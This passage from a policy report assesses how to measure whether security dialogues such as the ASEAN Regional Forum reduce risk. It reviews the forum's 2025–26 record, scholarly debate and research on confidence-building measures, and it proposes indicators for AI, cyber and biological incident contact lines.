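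Dialogue may be valuable in itself, as Pleil argues, but any claim that it has built trust still needs separate evidence. Counting a meeting as a success because it took place would make it impossible to identify meetings that failed.

### One year of the ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) publishes enough information for a rough score. ASEAN's July 2026 ministerial statement lists 18 activities for 2025–26, of which 11 were recurring meetings and 7 were workshops or training courses.

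Judging by their titles, four of the 18 were about ICT security: the annual meeting, which shared an entry with its study group, and three workshops on governance, identifying critical infrastructure and managing incidents. There was also one each on outer space, exercises against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism, and non-proliferation. No title names AI or biosecurity as its subject, although the CBRN course presumably covered biological attacks.

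The lengths of the listed activities add up to 37 days. Six of those days were spent on ICT security and five on a training course on ferry safety.

| Level | Record for 2025–26 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | All five workstreams met; seven workshops or courses | Good |
| Outputs delivered | A ten-year plan, a yearly security outlook and document templates; many summary reports unfinished | Partial |
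| Tools used in real incidents | Ministers mentioned no use of the contact directory | No public evidence |
| Conduct changed | Ministers credited the forum with building trust but gave no example | No public evidence |

The ministers expressed satisfaction with the "success" of all 18 activities, but in the same statement they noted that many summary reports were unfinished and asked co-chairs to submit final versions by 1 December 2026. They did not say how many were unfinished, and some of these reports may date from earlier years. One workshop had ended only two days before the ministers met, so its co-chairs had little time to write a report. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could judge an activity a success without a report on what happened.

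In May 2025 Australia and Malaysia proposed an online simulation for the directory's contacts, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum. Of all the proposals that spring, this one would probably have shown the most about whether the network works. It is not among the 18 activities, though it may have taken place within another meeting or may still be to come.

The Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV reported that the ministers in Manila noted a "high completion rate" for the forum's previous plan of action. That description fits the areas they singled out better than the whole plan. By May 2025, the date of the last known count, participants had completed just over half of the plan's 107 action lines. They had finished all the lines on ICT security and nine of the twelve on maritime security, but only three of the 22 on strengthening the forum as an institution. To reach even 80% overall by July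 2026, they would have had to complete another 30 lines in little more than a year.

A completion rate also gives every line the same weight. Eight of the eleven lines in the forum's separate work plan on preventive diplomacy were done by May 2025. The other three, which would probably have mattered most in a crisis, were a regional centre for reducing risks, voluntary mechanisms for preventive diplomacy, and a role for mediation.

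The score shows that the forum is active and gives ICT security regular attention. Its pace seems steady, since it had held six workshops or courses by early May 2026, compared with five by the same point a year earlier. But activity titles can't show whether officials discussed AI under another heading, as they very likely did at the ICT meeting. The score also wouldn't include a private call between two governments about an intrusion. Above all, nobody can tell from a list of activities whether a conflict in Asia has become less likely.

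### Is the forum a talking shop?

Academics have argued about this for most of the forum's life. Critics say it produces meetings and documents but doesn't solve security problems. David Martin Jones and Michael Smith, for example, have argued that its focus on confidence-building makes it nearly irrelevant in practice. A 2010 RSIS commentary argues that the forum failed to move on to preventive diplomacy because ASEAN prefers improvised arrangements to permanent ones.

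The critics have plenty of recent evidence. The forum held no preventive diplomacy activity between the summer of 2024 and May 2025. In Manila its ministers expressed concern about Myanmar, the Korean peninsula and the Middle East, and called for restraint in the South China Sea. RANE's *ASEAN Meetings Make Little Headway on Pressing Energy and Security Issues* (2026) concluded that ASEAN's foreign ministers' meetings that month had produced talks but no immediate collective action, although that judgment covers more than the forum. The forum's ministers seem to accept part of the criticism. Bernama's *New Plan Of Action To Future-Proof ARF Beyond 2025* (2025) reported that they wanted the next plan to contain "concrete measures and measurable goals".

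Defenders reply that critics are judging the forum by the wrong standard. Pacific Forum's *The Future of the ASEAN Regional Forum* describes the ARF as a process for building trust and norms, and says its founders never meant it to be an institution with its own powers. Katsumata goes further in *ASEAN's cooperative security enterprise*, claiming that the smaller states of Southeast Asia have used the forum to influence the policies of outside powers. He has also called it a "norm brewery", a place where states develop and practise shared expectations. On this view, getting Chinese and American officials used to consulting each other already counts as a result.

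The record shows a habit of dialogue. India will co-chair the ICT meeting and Pakistan the disaster relief meeting until 2029, so each will sit in a group that its rival helps to run. By 2025 China and the United States had agreed to co-chair a seminar with Thailand on marine debris, an uncontroversial subject. However, the seminar still had no date in May 2025, and it does not appear among the activities held by July 2026.

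It is harder to show that the habit affects behaviour outside the meeting room. If defenders call a quiet year a success and say a bad year would have been worse without the forum, no evidence could prove them wrong. A fairer test would be whether participants contact each other sooner after an incident than comparable rivals who share no forum. There doesn't seem to be any published data on this. The Indian missile in 2022 and the Chinese balloon in 2023 are not encouraging cases, because all the governments involved had belonged to the ARF for years.

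The Lowy Institute's *ASEAN Regional Forum* argues more modestly that even tedious meetings keep dangers visible and can serve as early warning. It suggests that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, and his counterparts might have benefited from something similar. But Grey had already chaired a conference of ambassadors in London during the Balkan wars of 1912–13, which helped to keep the great powers out of the fighting. When he proposed another conference in July 1914, Germany refused. A forum would have made the meeting easier to call, but it could not have made Germany willing to take part.

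Simon, in *The ASEAN Regional Forum*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that observers shouldn't expect much from ministers who meet for one day a year, and that preventive diplomacy would require a weaker rule against interference and less control by ASEAN. He expected neither change but thought the United States should keep attending. His position still seems right. The forum has few results to show, as its critics say, but its defenders explain well why governments keep coming. A sponsor of an AI measure could reasonably use the forum because the right officials attend, without assuming that their attendance reduces any risk.

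### Studies of whether confidence-building works

Little research tests the effect of confidence-building measures (CBMs) across many cases. The most useful data come from a project at the University of Tübingen. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, lists 303 security agreements and organisations that linked rival states between 1945 and 2006. The sample covers 125 rivalries, with one observation for each pair of states in each year, or 5,959 in total.

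They start from James Fearon's theory of why states fight when a settlement would cost both of them less. According to Fearon, states may misjudge each other's strength and intentions, may not trust each other to keep a bargain, or may be arguing over something they can't divide. A CBM can help by revealing information, making cheating easier to punish and breaking a quarrel into smaller issues. The researchers expected costly promises to work better than cheap ones, because a government with hostile plans is less likely to make them. They therefore ranked the measures on five levels:

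1. Exchanging information once, as in a declaration of peaceful intentions.
2. Accepting a single limit on behaviour, such as pulling troops back from a border.
3. Exchanging information repeatedly, through regular meetings or reports that follow a specified event.
4. Accepting lasting limits that others can verify.
5. Sharing control of defence or foreign policy, as in an alliance.

Bernauer and colleagues placed the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA) on the lowest level, despite its name, because its ministers didn't meet every year. A duty to report AI incidents would belong on the third level if governments put it in a treaty, but a voluntary text would not count because the dataset includes only treaties and formal organisations. The levels are based on theory and reflect how effective the researchers expected each measure to be, so the scale doesn't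 prove that the measures worked. Their manual mentions a companion article that calls CBMs the "missing link" in explaining why democracies seldom fight each other, but gives none of its results.

Yoram Haftel has come closer to testing the claim about habits of dialogue. In *Designing for Peace* (2007) he argued that regular meetings of high-level officials show governments what their counterparts want and how determined they are, which makes disputes easier to settle peacefully. He tested this by modelling statistically how the design of regional economic organisations in the 1980s and 1990s related to the number of militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force between states).

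Haftel (2012), in *Regional economic institutions and conflict mitigation*, used data on 25 regional economic organisations and a case study of ASEAN. He found fewer conflicts among members that had integrated their economies closely and whose representatives met regularly.

This is the best available support for the ARF's defenders, but it is indirect. Haftel studied organisations whose members trade with each other and would lose money in a war, whereas the ARF has no economic programme. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since governments that get on well find it easier to hold regular meetings.

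Hasenclever and Weiffen (2006) argue in *International institutions are the key* that institutions among democracies are particularly good at stopping disputes from turning into wars. If that is right, results from Western Europe won't carry over easily to a forum that includes China, North Korea and Russia.

Case studies of Europe's military confidence-building measures are only partly encouraging. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) finds that military exercises remained a source of conflict during the Cold War despite the rules on announcing them. The measures may still have kept some of those disputes from getting worse, but the evidence doesn't show whether they did.

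### Why a quiet decade proves little

The absence of a crisis is weak evidence that a dialogue has reduced risk, because most years would pass without a crisis anyway. Suppose two rivals have a 2% chance each year of a serious crisis caused by a misunderstanding, and a contact line halves it to 1%. If the years are independent, the chance of ten crisis-free years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, without the line and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with it. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the line halves the risk or does nothing should, after ten crisis-free years, be about 53% confident that it works.

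By a standard statistical rule, a researcher would need about 2,300 observations with a line and 2,300 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Each observation is one pair of states for one year, so a forum with ten tense pairs would take 230 years to supply the observations with a line.

The choice of cases can also distort the result. A researcher who looked only at rivals that had fought would miss those that confidence-building measures had kept at peace. Bernauer and colleagues therefore used a list of rivalries based on how threatened governments felt, which includes pairs that never used force. Even with this list, the measures can look better than they are if governments agree on them because relations are already improving. If governments agree on them because they are frightened, the measures can seem to accompany trouble.

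An organiser can learn more from incidents that nearly became crises. After a cyber intrusion or a stray drone, a researcher could ask both governments when they first spoke over the hotline, what they believed before the call and what they decided afterwards. If a minister had ordered a military response and cancelled it because of the call, that would be strong evidence that the hotline had reduced risk. Few governments would tell an outsider this within a year, but some might agree to open the records after ten years.

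### Indicators to fix in advance

Organisers should choose their indicators before the first meeting, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick the ones that make the dialogue look successful. The thresholds below are rough suggestions for a forum the size of the ARF. They are ambitious, but not unreasonably so compared with the existing cyber directories.

| Indicator | AI | Cyber | Biological |
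|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts, after one year | 20 of 28 participants, and four developers from at least two countries | 25 of 28 participants, with two contacts each | 20 of 28 participants, each with a health official and a diplomat |
| Replies to an unannounced test | 80% within two hours | 80% within two hours, including at weekends | 80% within 24 hours |
| Reports | A report on every event within 60 days | The same | The same, and 20 of the 27 states file their treaty declarations by 15 April |
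| Use in real incidents | Affected governments receive notice of half the incidents that later become known | Governments use the directory in half the known incidents where one suspects another | Neighbours hear directly about half the outbreaks that could spread to them |
| Conduct | Half of those notices arrive within 72 hours of the first suspicion | In three cases out of four, a government asks privately before it accuses publicly | In three cases out of four, neighbours impose no travel ban beyond WHO advice for two weeks |

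For the last two rows, somebody needs to compile a list of incidents from press reports, company disclosures and notices to the WHO. A university could do this, and it would have less reason than the co-chairs to make the result look good. There may be only two or three cases a year, so the compilers should give the actual numbers and combine three years of data before calculating any percentage. They should expect the count of AI incidents to rise at first if the arrangement works, because developers will report problems they would previously have kept to themselves.

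Governments can game some of these numbers. For example, two friendly countries could call each other every month to make the directory look well used. The compilers should therefore ask the contacts confidentially whether they have heard from a government that is on bad terms with their own, and how long it took to get a useful answer.

Organisers also need to decide beforehand what happens if the dialogue misses its targets. If fewer than 60% of contacts answer two tests in a row, they could postpone the next workshop and spend the money on repairing the contact list. If nobody has used the line after three years and several suitable incidents, they should ask the contacts why, and consider closing the line and sending members to the UN's directory instead. A government is much more likely to agree to that closure rule before it has an official running the line.
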